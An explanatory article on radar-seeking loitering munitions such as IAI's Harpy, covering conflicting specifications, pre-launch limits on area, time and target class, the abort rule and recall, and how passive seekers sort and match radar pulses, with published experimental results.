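# Radar-seeking loitering munitions and the limits on where, when and what they attack

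## What radar-seeking loitering munitions are and what limits them

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that can wait over an area before diving on a target. Most carry a camera, and a person watching the images decides what to attack. A smaller and older group carries an anti-radiation seeker, a passive receiver that detects radar signals and steers the weapon towards their source. The best known of these is the Harpy, made by the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). Its operators choose a region and a type of radar before launch. The Harpy then flies to the region, circles there, possibly for hours, and dives on a radar whose signal matches a stored description, without anyone approving the attack.

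Radar-seeking loitering munitions matter to the debate about autonomous weapons because they are already in service. In a 2014 post for the law site Just Security, Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), wrote that autonomous weapons did not generally exist and named the Harpy as the exception. In an extract on the CNAS site, he called the underlying technology "not particularly sophisticated" and several decades old (CNAS, 2014).

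### Why crews switch their radars off

Air-defence units find distant aircraft by radar. An antenna sends out radio pulses and a receiver picks up the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the aircraft's distance, and the antenna's heading gives its direction. Typically one radar searches a wide area of sky while another tracks a single aircraft precisely enough to guide a missile. Cameras and heat sensors can do part of this work, but only at shorter range and in reasonable weather, so a missile battery with its radars off can detect almost nothing far away.

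Every pulse also reveals the radar's position to anyone with a suitable receiver. A pulse spreads out on its way to an aircraft, so its strength there falls as 1/R², where R is the distance. The echo spreads out again on the way back, so its strength at the radar falls as 1/R⁴. Doubling the distance cuts the signal reaching the aircraft to a quarter and the echo reaching the radar to a sixteenth. An aircraft can therefore usually detect a radar well before the radar detects the aircraft.

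Air forces exploit this with anti-radiation missiles, fast missiles that home on radar signals and have only minutes to find their target. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) describes an old countermeasure in which air-defence crews transmit for perhaps a few seconds and switch off before an aircraft carrying a missile such as the American HARM can get a fix. Many crews then drive their truck-mounted radars away, because some newer missiles can fly on to the last position they measured. To hit such a radar, a pilot must be within range, with a missile ready, during the few seconds when it transmits. Once the missile has missed, the crew can switch on again.

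A slower weapon that stays overhead for hours closes this gap. Boaz Levy, then head of IAI's missile division, made this case in 2019 when the company launched the Mini Harpy, a small member of the family. In Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, he describes targets that "'blink' for a few seconds at a time" and a weapon that waits in the air for them to appear. Levy was selling the product, but the reasoning doesn't depend on his word. A crew that suspects a weapon is overhead can transmit and risk a hit, or stay silent and guide no missiles. Both outcomes help the attacker, and soldiers count both as suppression of air defences, which means destroying an enemy's air-defence radars and missiles or forcing them to stay switched off.

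### Where the Harpy came from

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the idea of radar-seeking loitering munitions to Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon. Israeli forces there used anti-radiation missiles and decoy drones together against air defences with great success. Israel drew on that experience to build the Harpy, which combines the drone's endurance with the missile's seeker and warhead in one airframe. Germany, Britain and the United States began similar projects but cancelled them, which left Israel dominant in the export market.

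Sources disagree about when the Harpy entered service. *Loitering Munitions* (2017), a data sheet from Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, puts its introduction in 1990. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) has it entering service in the early 1990s. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), claims more than 40 years of operational experience in the field, which would mean service before late 1985. The later dates fit the rest of the record better, and IAI may be counting from the start of development in the 1980s.

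### The family and its conflicting figures

The family consists of four Israeli weapons (the Harpy, Harpy NG, Harop and Mini Harpy) and one Taiwanese weapon, the Chien Hsiang. The Harpy NG ("new generation") is a revised Harpy, the Harop is a larger related weapon with a camera, and the Mini Harpy carries both a camera and an anti-radiation seeker. Taiwan's state arms developer, NCSIST, builds the Chien Hsiang. It looks so much like a Harpy that some journalists call it a near-copy, but NCSIST officials say the likeness is coincidental.

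Published figures for these weapons disagree, often by a factor of two or more, so the table gives each source its own row. Most of the figures originate with IAI. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) is the fullest independent compilation, but it is based on brochures, press releases and news reports. Watts and Bode, both political scientists, warn that they have neither observed tests nor used the weapons. Besides the Harpy brochure, the table draws on IAI's *HAROP* (2025), IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) and an undated product page. In the last column, "autonomous" means that the weapon selects and attacks a target with no human decision after launch. "Operator-approved" means that a person sees the target through a camera and must order or approve the attack.

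| Weapon | Source | Date | Endurance | Range | Warhead | Sensors | Control mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Center for the Study of the Drone | 1990 | 2 h | 400 km | 32 kg | — | — |
| Harpy | Watts and Bode | development from the 1980s | 9 h | 200 km | high explosive | anti-radiation seeker | autonomous |
| Harpy | IAI, brochure | — | — | — | — | anti-radiation seeker | autonomous |
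| Harpy NG | Center for the Study of the Drone | 2016 | 9 h | — | 15 kg | — | — |
| Harpy NG | Defense Update | 2016 | about 6 h (loitering) | — | 15 kg | anti-radiation seeker | autonomous |
| Harop | Center for the Study of the Drone | 2009 | 6 h | 1,000 km | 23 kg | — | — |
| Harop | Watts and Bode | 2009 | 9 h | 200 km | high explosive | daylight and infrared cameras | operator-approved; some analysts say autonomous |
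| Harop | IAI, brochure | — | 9 h | — | — | daylight and infrared cameras | operator-approved |
| Mini Harpy | Janes | 2019 | 2 h | 100 km | about 8 kg | anti-radiation seeker and camera | — |
| Mini Harpy | IAI, product page | — | at least 80 min | 100 km | 7 kg | anti-radiation seeker and cameras | either |
| Mini Harpy | IAI, brochure | — | 1 h | 100 km | 7 kg | anti-radiation seeker and cameras | operator in the loop, but also "automatic search and engagement" |
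| Chien Hsiang | Watts and Bode | first shown 2017 | 5 h | 1,000 km | high explosive | anti-radiation seeker and cameras | possibly autonomous |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from mixing up variants. When IAI announced the Harpy NG in 2016, it described a seeker that covers much lower radio frequencies and a move to the Harop's airframe, which gives longer range and loiter time. The 2025 brochure calls the weapon simply Harpy but advertises the same improvements. Most likely, IAI now sells the new generation under the old name, and the nine-hour figure applies to the new airframe and the two-hour figure to the original. Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, an American vendor's page for the IAI weapon, also gives missions of up to nine hours, but this isn't independent confirmation because the vendor is repeating its supplier.

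Other gaps between figures may arise because the figures measure different things. A nine-hour flight covers 900 km even at 100 km/h, so the Harop's 200 km can hardly be the total distance it can fly. It may be how far from the launcher it can operate. Neither explanation helps much with the Mini Harpy. All three of its endurance figures come from IAI, and the one in the latest brochure is half what the company announced in 2019.

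### Harpy is not Harop

The Harop has a camera through which an operator can inspect a target, and the Harpy does not, though many accounts treat them as one weapon. IAI describes the Harpy as an autonomous anti-radiation weapon and the Harop as a camera-guided weapon with a "man in the loop". It drew that contrast in its 2016 announcement and again when it unveiled a naval version of the Harop. The trade press also drew it, for instance in AIN's *New Loitering Munitions Feature in Growing IAI Portfolio* (2016).

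Other sources disagree. According to StrategyPage, operators steer the Harpy using onboard video. Airforce Technology describes the Harop as having an anti-radar homing system as well as cameras. The most serious disagreement comes from SIPRI, whose researchers say both the Harop and the Harpy NG have two modes, one autonomous and one with a human in the loop. They add that the autonomous mode seems to be only for attacking air defences.

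The Harpy and the Harop are easy to confuse. The Harop is sometimes called the Harpy 2, and the Harpy NG has shared its airframe since 2016, so photographs are little help in telling them apart. Watts and Bode also mention work on a data link that would let a distant operator designate targets for the Harpy itself. IAI's Harop brochure uses the phrases "autonomous platform operation" and "man-in-the-loop attack" a line apart. The first most naturally refers to flying and the second to choosing the target.

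IAI's advertising for the Mini Harpy is the best evidence that the standard Harop has no anti-radiation seeker. The company sells the Mini Harpy as the only loitering munition with both a camera and an anti-radiation seeker, and says it combines the advantages of the Harop and the Harpy. Neither claim would make sense if the Harop already had both sensors. (The word "only" looks doubtful anyway, since Watts and Bode list both sensors for the Chien Hsiang.) Special versions for particular customers remain possible. Still, it is sensible to assume by default that the Harpy and Harpy NG are autonomous, that the Harop needs an operator's approval to attack, and that any reported "Harpy" attack with a picture from the munition's camera was probably carried out by a Harop.

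### Three limits

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that most loitering munitions fall outside this definition, at least as their makers advertise them, because a person authorises each strike, but that many writers do call the Harpy autonomous. Since nobody can authorise a Harpy's strikes, people can control it only through what they fix before launch. *Autonomous weapons are already here* (World Economic Forum, 2017), a summary of the SIPRI survey, lists three things that people fix in advance for loitering weapons: the geographical area, the loitering time and the category of target.

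The area limit is the search area, where the weapon waits and looks for signals. According to SIPRI, the weapon reaches this area by satellite navigation or along a pre-programmed route, and switches on its seeker only on arrival. Setting a search area does not specify which radars are inside it. SIPRI's researchers distinguish loitering weapons from ordinary guided munitions on the basis that the operator aims a loitering weapon at a target area rather than a predefined target.

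The time limit is the loiter time, which is how long the weapon can wait and search before its mission ends. Loiter time is shorter than endurance because the flight out uses part of the fuel or battery. In its brochure, IAI lists the Mini Harpy with an endurance of one hour, a range of 100 km and a speed of 200 knots (about 370 km/h). Flying the full 100 km at that speed would take about 16 minutes and leave about 44 for the search, and a slower cruise would leave less.

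The third limit is the target class, the kind of object the weapon may attack, defined by what its sensor can measure. For an anti-radiation seeker, the class is emitters, devices that send out radio signals, and here mostly radars. The seeker compares each signal it receives with an emitter library, a set of stored signal descriptions, and counts a signal that fits an entry as a match. The class is therefore defined strictly by signals. The planner chooses the entries with enemy air-defence radars in mind, but the seeker cannot determine from a pulse whether a radar belongs to the enemy or what stands next to it.

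Guided weapons have long had similar but much tighter limits. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) explains that the seekers of homing munitions can also search for targets, but only briefly and within a small area, which keeps the result close to what the person firing intended. If an anti-radiation missile flies for five minutes and a Harpy NG waits for six hours, the information behind the Harpy NG's launch has 72 times as long to go out of date as crews move, ships pass and other radars start to transmit.

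Setting an area, a time and a target class gives a person more control over what the weapon hits in some places than in others. Over open sea where the only matching radars belong to enemy warships, that person has settled almost everything except which ship is hit and when. If the same settings are used over a busy coast with friendly units and civilian traffic, the target depends much more on which matching radar happens to transmit first.

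## A Harpy mission step by step

In the version of the Harpy that IAI advertises, people make all the decisions about an attack before launch. The weapon then follows a fixed sequence, moving from one step to another whenever a preset condition occurs. IAI hasn't published the complete sequence, so the table combines SIPRI's general account of radar-seeking loitering weapons with IAI's statements about the Harpy, many of which Watts and Bode collected in their catalogue.

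| State | Condition that ends it | Next state | Who or what applies the condition, and on what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The search area, emitter library and any target priorities are in the weapon's memory | Ready | Planners, using intelligence about enemy radars and the area |
| Ready in the canister | Launch order | Flight to the area | A commander, using the same intelligence |
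| Flight to the area | Arrival | Search | The navigation system, using satellite signals or a stored route |
| Search | Match | Dive | The seeker, using radio signals |
| Search | End of the loiter time | Disposal, usually by self-destruction | The weapon's computer, using limits set before launch |
| Dive | Arrival at a radar that is still transmitting | Impact | The seeker, using the radar's signal |
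| Dive | Loss of the signal | Search | The seeker, using the absence of a signal |

### What people decide before launch

IAI tells customers they can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". Planners still need a description of the radar's signal, because the seeker can find only radars in its emitter library, and they need some reason to expect such a radar in the area.

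Part of that second need is about money. In *Army of None*, the retired US Navy officer Bryan McGrath discusses the TASM, an American anti-ship missile of the 1980s that could search for ships on its own. He would have wanted to know that a target was there before firing one, because missiles are expensive and he might have to fight again the next day. The same reasoning applies to the Harpy, which doesn't come back if it finds nothing. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, South Korea bought 100 Harpies in 1997 for about $50 million, or roughly $500,000 each.

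Planners also have to judge what else is in the area. SIPRI describes this duty for the British Brimstone and the Norwegian Naval Strike Missile, which search an assigned area much as loitering weapons do. The operator has to assess whether friendly forces or civilians are at risk there and program the missile accordingly. No comparable procedure for the Harpy is public, so outsiders don't know who in an air force approves a search area or how recent the supporting intelligence has to be.

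Defense Update reports that the crew tests the seeker with a radar simulator just before launch. The test can show that the seeker works, but not that the library describes the right radars or that the area contains no other radars like them. The commander also decides how many weapons to send. A battery has three trucks carrying 18 Harpys each, so it can put up to 54 in the air for a coordinated attack.

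### What happens after launch

On the flight out, the Harpy only has to navigate. Palladyne AI, the American vendor, claims that the weapon can operate where satellite navigation is unavailable, but doesn't explain how.

Planners can also load an order of priority, so a match doesn't always lead straight to a dive. According to SIPRI, a weapon that cannot find its preferred target is supposed to move on to a secondary one, and the Harpy NG can carry several such scenarios. How long the weapon bypasses lower-priority radars before attacking one isn't public.

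Once the dive begins, the seeker steers the weapon toward the source of the signal. IAI advertises a vertical strike as the most destructive, and Palladyne AI also mentions shallow dives. If the weapon has no radio link, the people who launched it get no report of the result. They can listen for the radar themselves, but if they hear nothing, they can't tell whether it was destroyed or its crew switched it off. *Army of None* describes how the American Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile with a satellite link, avoids this problem. Its operators can use the missile's sensors to inspect a target that another missile has already hit, and divert it if the target is damaged enough.

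Scharre's summary of who decides what in a Harpy attack has become the standard one. He writes that the person who launches a Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radars within a general area and period, "but the Harpy itself chooses the specific radar it destroys" (quoted in *In Army of None, a field guide to the coming world*, Crichton's 2018 review of Scharre's book).

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines an autonomous weapon by what a human has not decided, namely which specific targets to attack. It deliberately avoids applying the word "decision" to the weapon, because that would raise questions about machine intelligence and free will. On this definition, saying that the Harpy "chooses" a radar need not imply that it has judgement. Planners write a rule, and which radar the weapon attacks under that rule depends on where it is and which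 crews are transmitting. The enemy's crews therefore have some influence on which radar is attacked, and the person who ordered the launch has no further say.

### The abort rule

The Harpy can still break off its attack during the dive. Watts and Bode quote IAI's product page, which lists a function to "abort attack in case of target shut down". If the radar stops transmitting, the weapon abandons the dive and returns to its loiter pattern, where it can attack the same radar or another one. News reports credit Taiwan's Chien Hsiang with the same function. Officials at NCSIST, its developer, say it can then loiter over a distance of more than 500 km in case the radar comes back on. These claims all come from manufacturers or the press, and no independent test of the function appears to be public.

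If the radar switches off during the weapon's dive, the weapon loses the signal it was steering by and may well miss, so breaking off the dive saves it for another attempt. A crew that switches off its radar in time therefore protects it only while it stays off.

IAI hasn't said how long a signal must be missing before the weapon breaks off its attack. A search radar's antenna usually rotates and points away from the Harpy for most of each turn, so the software presumably tolerates short gaps. The weapon must also be unable to pull out of its dive below some height, so a crew that notices the attack late could switch off its radar and still lose it. If a Harpy began a vertical dive at 1,000 m and kept to its reported top speed in level flight, 185 km/h, it would hit the ground after about 20 seconds. A real dive would probably be faster.

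Under this rule, the weapon breaks off its dive only if it loses the radar's signal. If a bus full of civilians stops beside the radar when the weapon is halfway down, the dive continues because the radar is still transmitting. The dive also continues if the crew walks out with raised hands to surrender but leaves the radar running. If the crew switches the radar off first, the weapon breaks off, whether the crew is surrendering or only hiding and planning to fight on ten minutes later. If anyone turns the radar back on, the weapon can attack again.

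A person watching through a camera could respond to the bus or the raised hands. According to SIPRI, operators of loitering weapons in operator-approved mode can abort an attack until a few seconds before impact. The Harpy's rule is also called an abort, but it serves to avoid wasting some weapons and would spare a bystander only by coincidence.

### Firing a missile at a known radar

Anti-radiation missiles also home on a radar's signal without further help, and they too may be impossible to recall. Lipton (2023), in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*, notes that homing munitions generally cannot be called back after firing, and cites Scharre's comparison with a police dog sent after a suspect. Unlike the Harpy, these missiles are fired at a target that somebody has already chosen.

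Scharre and Horowitz attribute this difference to flight time, using the American HARM as their example. They list the Harpy's maximum range as 500 km and its top speed as 185 km/h, so a flight to maximum range takes at least 500/185 ≈ 2.7 hours. The HARM has a maximum range of 90 km and a top speed of more than 1,200 km/h, so it covers that distance in about 90/1,200 = 0.075 hours, or four and a half minutes.

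The divisions are correct, but 2.7 hours is probably too low for the Harpy. StrategyPage gives the same top speed but an endurance of six hours. According to FlightGlobal's report on the South Korean purchase, the Harpy loiters for two hours about 400 km from its launcher. The flight out alone takes 2.2 hours at top speed, so the whole flight lasts more than four hours and could cover about 770 km. If FlightGlobal is right, Scharre and Horowitz's 500 km can't be the total distance flown, and their 2.7 hours is best read as a minimum. The Center for the Study of the Drone lists the original Harpy with a range of 400 km and an endurance of only two hours, which is probably the time left for searching after a 400 km flight, as in FlightGlobal's report.

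The HARM's flight time of four and a half minutes is also rough. The missile's top speed may be well above 1,200 km/h, which would shorten the flight, but no missile flies at top speed all the way. Neither correction changes the comparison much. In two hours of loitering at top speed, a Harpy could fly a search pattern 370 km long, four times the HARM's range.

Scharre and Horowitz argue that because a HARM has so little time in the air, it is useful only against a specific radar that somebody has already found. If the missile arrives and finds no target, it soon runs out of fuel. So the pilot has to know when firing that a particular radar is there, and that information is at most a few minutes old when the missile arrives. In FlightGlobal's example, the Harpy commander's information is more than two hours old when the search begins and more than four hours old when it ends.

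Scharre and Horowitz point out that the sensor and software in a loitering munition may be no more sophisticated than those in a guided missile. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and these too may recognise only a class of target. Pilots control which target these missiles attack by making sure that only the intended one will be in view when the seeker switches on. This method does not work for a similar seeker in a slow aircraft with hours of fuel, because nobody can know what will come into view.

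Some critics object that every homing missile selects its own target and that the line between the two kinds of weapon is artificial. Scharre and Horowitz reply that autonomous weapons would then be almost three-quarters of a century old, and the debate about them would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". This reply is more about how to use a word than about the substance of the objection. The difference in flight times is a better answer. In four hours, one unit can leave the area and another can move in, and the Harpy's rule would apply to the new unit without anyone having considered it.

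### The datalink, and whether anyone can recall a Harpy

A radio link would let people keep making targeting decisions after launch. Around 2000 the trade magazine Flight International reported that IAI was developing a Harpy with a datalink and a second, camera-based sensor. IAI planned for a "squadron" of the weapons to loiter over one area, receive continuous updates on possible targets, and attack in an order of priority set by a ground station or an aircraft. If 54 Harpys with identical libraries circle over one area, several may dive on the first radar that transmits. The link would let an operator spread them across different targets.

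It isn't clear whether IAI ever delivered this version. An undated Flight International report on a $100 million sale said that China would receive the latest Harpy, with a datalink through which an operator could assign the weapon to a specific emitter. A later Flight International report, from about the start of 2005, contradicts this, describing the datalink as a feature of an improved version still to come. That report, about an American demand that Israel abandon an upgrade of China's Harpys, dated the Chinese purchase to 1994 and the upgrade contract to 2003. A further report on FlightGlobal said that the datalink and the double sensor belonged to a new aircraft that IAI had developed in parallel with its Harpy upgrade. This last account fits IAI's later products best, since the two-way link appeared on the Harop and the double sensor on the Mini Harpy.

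Even if some Harpys did receive the link, these reports describe using it to allocate targets and don't mention calling off an attack. A receiver that accepts a new target could in principle also accept an order to stop, but only while the weapon is within radio range. The usual radio signals travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them between a ground station and a distant, low-flying aircraft. For a weapon at 3,000 m, the limit is about 225 km, well short of the 400 km at which FlightGlobal says the Harpy loiters. Beyond that limit, an aircraft or a satellite would have to relay the order.

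IAI's current brochures for the Harpy and the Harop, both issued in October 2025, suggest that the standard Harpy cannot be recalled. The company says the Harop "may be aborted if required" and lists "attack and abort capability" among its highlights. It calls the Harpy "fully autonomous and independent" and "Fire and Forget", and mentions no way for an operator to stop it. IAI would probably advertise an abort option for the Harpy if it had one.

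That is still inferred from what the sources don't mention. Customers may have special versions, and air forces have good reason not to disclose a link that an enemy could attack. Defense Update reports that each battery has a ground control station, but what the station can do after launch isn't public. SIPRI says the Harpy NG has a mode with a human in the loop. If that is correct, at least this version has a link. Scharre and Horowitz place the Harpy among weapons that people can neither monitor nor halt, but their sources include IAI's own product page and the trade press, so this isn't independent confirmation that the Harpy can't be recalled. Bode and Watts write in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it is unclear whether anyone has fielded weapons such as the Harpy in autonomous mode.

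When Scharre asked McGrath what he would most like in a future weapon, McGrath chose a datalink over autonomy, because he would fire a weapon with more confidence if he could update it in flight. Scharre cautions that an advanced enemy will try to jam the link. A Harpy that could be recalled would therefore also need a rule for what to do when it loses contact. SIPRI describes a cautious rule in another Israeli system, Trophy, which shoots down rockets aimed at armoured vehicles. When Trophy is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, it reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. A Harpy with the same rule would stop attacking whenever the link failed, so an enemy could disarm it by jamming.

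## How the seeker decides that a signal is a target

If nobody can recall a Harpy after launch, it attacks whatever its seeker matches, even if the match is wrong. No manufacturer publishes the design of a seeker in service, but public research on passive receivers in general describes three steps. The receiver measures each pulse, sorts the pulses by source, and compares each source with the emitter library.

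### Measuring and sorting the pulses

For every pulse, the receiver records the arrival time, radio frequency, pulse width (how long the pulse lasts), strength and direction. *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods that turn these records into a list of separate radars. Frequency and pulse width depend on the transmitter's design and the radar's current task, since a radar may use one width to search and another to track. Strength is a poorer guide to the type of radar because it also depends on distance and on where the antenna points. The receiver finds the direction by comparing the signal at several antennas, and an anti-radiation seeker uses the same measurement to steer.

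The interval between pulses is harder to measure. If only one radar transmits, the receiver can subtract each arrival time from the next. When several transmit, their pulses arrive mixed together and consecutive pulses often come from different radars, so the receiver must first sort them by source, which engineers call "deinterleaving". The classic method relies on a steady radar's pulses repeating at regular intervals.

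Suppose, with invented numbers, that one radar transmits a pulse every 1,000 microseconds and another every 700. Pulses from the first arrive at 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 microseconds, and pulses from the second at 150, 850, 1,550, 2,250 and 2,950. These nine pulses form 36 pairs. If a computer counts how often each gap between paired pulses occurs, the two true intervals stand out because 700 occurs four times and 1,000 three times, while most gaps between pulses from different radars occur only once. But 1,400 also occurs three times, because it is twice 700. In a longer recording, such multiples and chance coincidences produce many false peaks in the count.

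Counting every pair also becomes slow, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pulses. Comparing only near neighbours is faster, but a single lost pulse then spoils the gaps around it. Other software starts with a trial interval, looks for a pulse at roughly the expected time, and continues from there to build a chain. The whole chain is wrong if its first two pulses came from different radars.

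Measuring direction makes the pulses easier to sort. Radars usually stand in different places, so the receiver can first group pulses by direction and then sort only those within each group. It still has to use the pulses themselves to separate two radars on the same hill, or one behind the other.

### Comparing a signal with the library

After sorting, the receiver has a frequency, a pulse width and a pulse interval for each source. The simplest entries in the emitter library give a permitted range for each measurement. An invented entry might read 9.30 to 9.40 GHz, 0.9 to 1.1 microseconds and 480 to 520 microseconds. A source at 9.36 GHz that sends a 1.02-microsecond pulse every 497 microseconds would match this entry, but would not if the interval were 610 microseconds. Some receivers also examine features within each pulse, such as whether its frequency rises. According to Qu and colleagues,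 these details can distinguish radars whose other measurements overlap, but they take more computing power.

Somebody has to collect the radar descriptions in the seeker's library beforehand. *The E-Intelligence System* (2022) describes this as an effort to record every operating mode and frequency of an opponent's radars, and to track new radars and modes. The library lacks anything introduced since the last recording. An army can also avoid using some modes in peacetime so that nobody records them, and a radar that switches to such a mode in war may no longer match its library entry.

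### How wide a tolerance to allow

The ranges must have some width because every measurement contains errors and no two radars of the same model transmit identically. A wider range makes the seeker less likely to miss a real target but more likely to accept another emitter.

A simplified calculation shows how the width of the accepted ranges affects the chance of matching a real target. If the errors in each measurement follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a range that extends one σ to either side of the true value contains about 68% of measurements, two σ about 95%, and three σ about 99.7%. A match requires frequency, pulse width and interval all to fall within their ranges. If the errors are independent, a real target passes all three tests about 32% of the time (0.683³) with one-σ ranges, 87% with two-σ ranges and 99% with three-σ ranges.

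Together, the three ranges form a box whose volume grows with the cube of its width. If signals from other emitters are spread evenly around it, the widest box, which is three times as wide as the narrowest, contains 27 times as many of them. Averaging over many pulses reduces measurement errors and allows a smaller box, but it can't remove the differences between individual radars.

Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, measured a similar trade-off with a neural network that can decline to label a signal when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They used two sets of synthetic radar pulses, each with five pulse types, at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 decibels (dB). The signal is a hundredth as strong as the noise at −20 dB, equally strong at 0 dB, and about 63 times as strong at 18 dB.

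When the network had to label every pulse, it labelled 86.4% of the harder set correctly. When the threshold was set so that it refused to label a fifth of them, 95.0% of the remaining labels were correct. Per 100 pulses, refusing cut wrong labels from about 14 to 4 and correct labels from about 86 to 76. In the easier set, refusing raised the share of labels that were correct from 95.2% to 99.7%. The benefit was greatest in heavy noise.

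A Harpy risks less than an anti-radiation missile does by ignoring a doubtful signal, because it can keep circling. This advantage shrinks against a crew that transmits only briefly, since the doubtful signal may be the only one the seeker receives. IAI hasn't said how strict the Harpy's matching is, or whether a customer can adjust it.

### Radars that change their signals

Library matching works best on a radar with a constant signal, but modern military radars often vary theirs. Some change the interval between pulses, either at random (called jitter) or in a repeating pattern. Others change frequency with every pulse. According to Qu and colleagues, methods that count gaps typically fail once jitter exceeds 10 to 15% of the average interval. For a radar that transmits about every 1,000 microseconds, a random shift of 150 microseconds either way would spread the peak so widely that it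 could not be distinguished from the others. Methods that build chains of pulses tolerate only about 5 to 10% jitter.

Software-defined radars, which generate their signals in software, make the problem worse. White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026), in *RadarML*, note that these radars can change their frequency, bandwidth, power, pulse length and internal pulse pattern from one pulse to the next. White, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *BladeSEI*, add that one such transmitter could imitate several radars at once. A receiver would then list radars that don't exist, and a decoy could use the same technique to produce a match on purpose.

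One way to handle a radar that changes frequency is to widen its library entry to cover every frequency it can use. If the radar jumps around within 600 MHz, an entry 100 MHz wide has to become six times as wide, and up to six times as many other emitters may then fit it. The entry can instead describe the pattern of the jumps, but only if somebody recorded that pattern before the war. Direction helps with sorting because a radar can't move between one pulse and the next, so pulses from the same place can be grouped together. Direction can't identify the type of radar, though.

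Many modern radars also use low power and spread it over a wide band of frequencies, so a distant receiver cannot distinguish some pulses from noise. This protection is weaker against a loitering munition. A reconnaissance aircraft may listen from 200 km away, while a Harpy may circle 10 km from the radar, where the same signal is 400 times as strong.

### What published experiments show

Open research on radar recognition has few real recordings to work with. Agnihotri and Kaur (2026) explain in *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* that secrecy and export rules keep intercepted signals out of publications, so researchers rely on synthetic data. White and colleagues write in *RadarML* that very few papers use recorded signals and that differing definitions make the papers' results hard to compare.

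*A Masked Representation Alignment-Based Self-Supervised Learning Method for Radar Emitter Recognition* (Zuo, Ren and Li, 2026) is an exception. Zuo, Ren and Li trained a neural network to identify the type of radar from the frequency, width and interval of the pulses in a sequence of 64. They tested it on simulated pulses from five types of radar and on three sets of real pulses that satellites had intercepted. It correctly identified 99.25% of the simulated samples and 95.47% of the samples in a real set of 14 land-based types. The hardest set had 11 types of ship radar with 50 test samples each, and the network identified 86.68% of them correctly, which is about 73 errors in 550.

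The older networks that Zuo and colleagues used for comparison were also less accurate on real signals. The best of those that learned only from labelled examples reached 91.32% accuracy on simulated pulses but less than 85% on every real set. Accuracy measured only in simulation therefore probably overstates how well a method works on real signals.

Even the real sets were cleaner than the signals on a battlefield. At least two analysts labelled each recording, and they could consult a database of known emitters and where each was deployed. They dropped every recording they could not label with confidence. The network therefore never processed those difficult signals, nor any from a type of radar missing from its training. A Harpy's seeker may receive both, with no analyst to remove them.

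The number of pulses matters too. A search radar might plausibly have a beam 1.5 degrees wide and an antenna that turns once every six seconds. The beam would then point at any one receiver for 25 milliseconds per turn. At 1,000 pulses a second, the receiver would get 25 pulses per turn, so it would need three passes, over at least 12 seconds, to collect 64. A crew that transmits for only a few seconds might not give the seeker that many. Radars also leak weaker pulses in other directions, though, and a nearby seeker could use those as well.

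The *BladeSEI* experiment shows how noise affects a harder task, telling apart individual transmitters of the same model by tiny differences in their hardware. White and colleagues recorded 12 radio transmitters from a single production batch in an echo-absorbing chamber, then added noise by computer. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of each transmitter's pulses that the software finds, and has a maximum of 1. Their best network scored above 0.98 at 25 dB but only 0.71 or 0.57 at 10 dB, depending on the pulse. At 0 dB it was little better than guessing. Training and test pulses came from the same receiver channel and the same session, and the researchers warn that a network may learn quirks of the receiver instead of the transmitter. They also recorded the transmitters on a second day and after heating them, but left testing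 on those recordings for later work.

A weapon that attacks a class of radar has to sort pulses, though it doesn't need to tell individual sets apart. Published results for pulse sorting are poor. Agnihotri and Kaur tested sorting software on a public synthetic dataset with about nine radars active at a time, without telling the software how many there were. The F1 score was about 0.58. The software reported about 19 groups of pulses on average, so it had often split one radar into several. In easier tests with five radars, it scored about 0.83 on clean signals and 0.73 when 30% of pulses were missing, false pulses were common and the timing was noisy. Their paper is a preprint, so these figures haven't been peer reviewed.

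Researchers disagree about whether missing pulses or false pulses do more harm. In Agnihotri and Kaur's tests, losing 30% of the pulses cut the score to about 0.75, while adding 30% false pulses left it near 0.81. *A Mask-Assisted Radar Signal Sorting Method Based on Digitized PDW and U1DADM* reports that accuracy falls faster with false pulses than with missing ones. The two projects used different software and data, so the answer probably depends on the method.

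Processing speed is another limit. Agnihotri and Kaur's software handled about 15,000 pulses a second on an ordinary Apple processor, but Qu and colleagues define a dense environment as more than 100,000 pulses a second. Purpose-built hardware would be faster, but a small expendable aircraft has limited space and power for it.

| Experiment | Task | Signals | Noise | Unknown emitters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
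| Zuo and colleagues | Name the radar type | Simulated, 5 types | Measurement noise, lost and false pulses | None | 99.25% correct |
| Zuo and colleagues | Name the radar type | Real, 14 land-based types | As received; no dB figure | None; analysts removed doubtful recordings | 95.47% correct |
| Zuo and colleagues | Name the radar type | Real, 11 ship types | As received; no dB figure | None; analysts removed doubtful recordings | 86.68% correct |
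| Rabie and colleagues | Name the pulse type | Two synthetic sets, 5 types each | −20 to 18 dB | None; the network could refuse uncertain pulses | 95.0% and 99.7% of accepted labels correct, with a fifth refused |
| White and colleagues, *BladeSEI* | Identify one of 12 transmitters | Recorded in a test chamber | 25, 10 and 0 dB | None | F1 above 0.98; 0.71 or 0.57; near chance |
| Agnihotri and Kaur | Sort pulses by source | Synthetic, about 9 radars at a time | Realistic timing patterns; no dB figure | Number of radars unknown | F1 about 0.58 |

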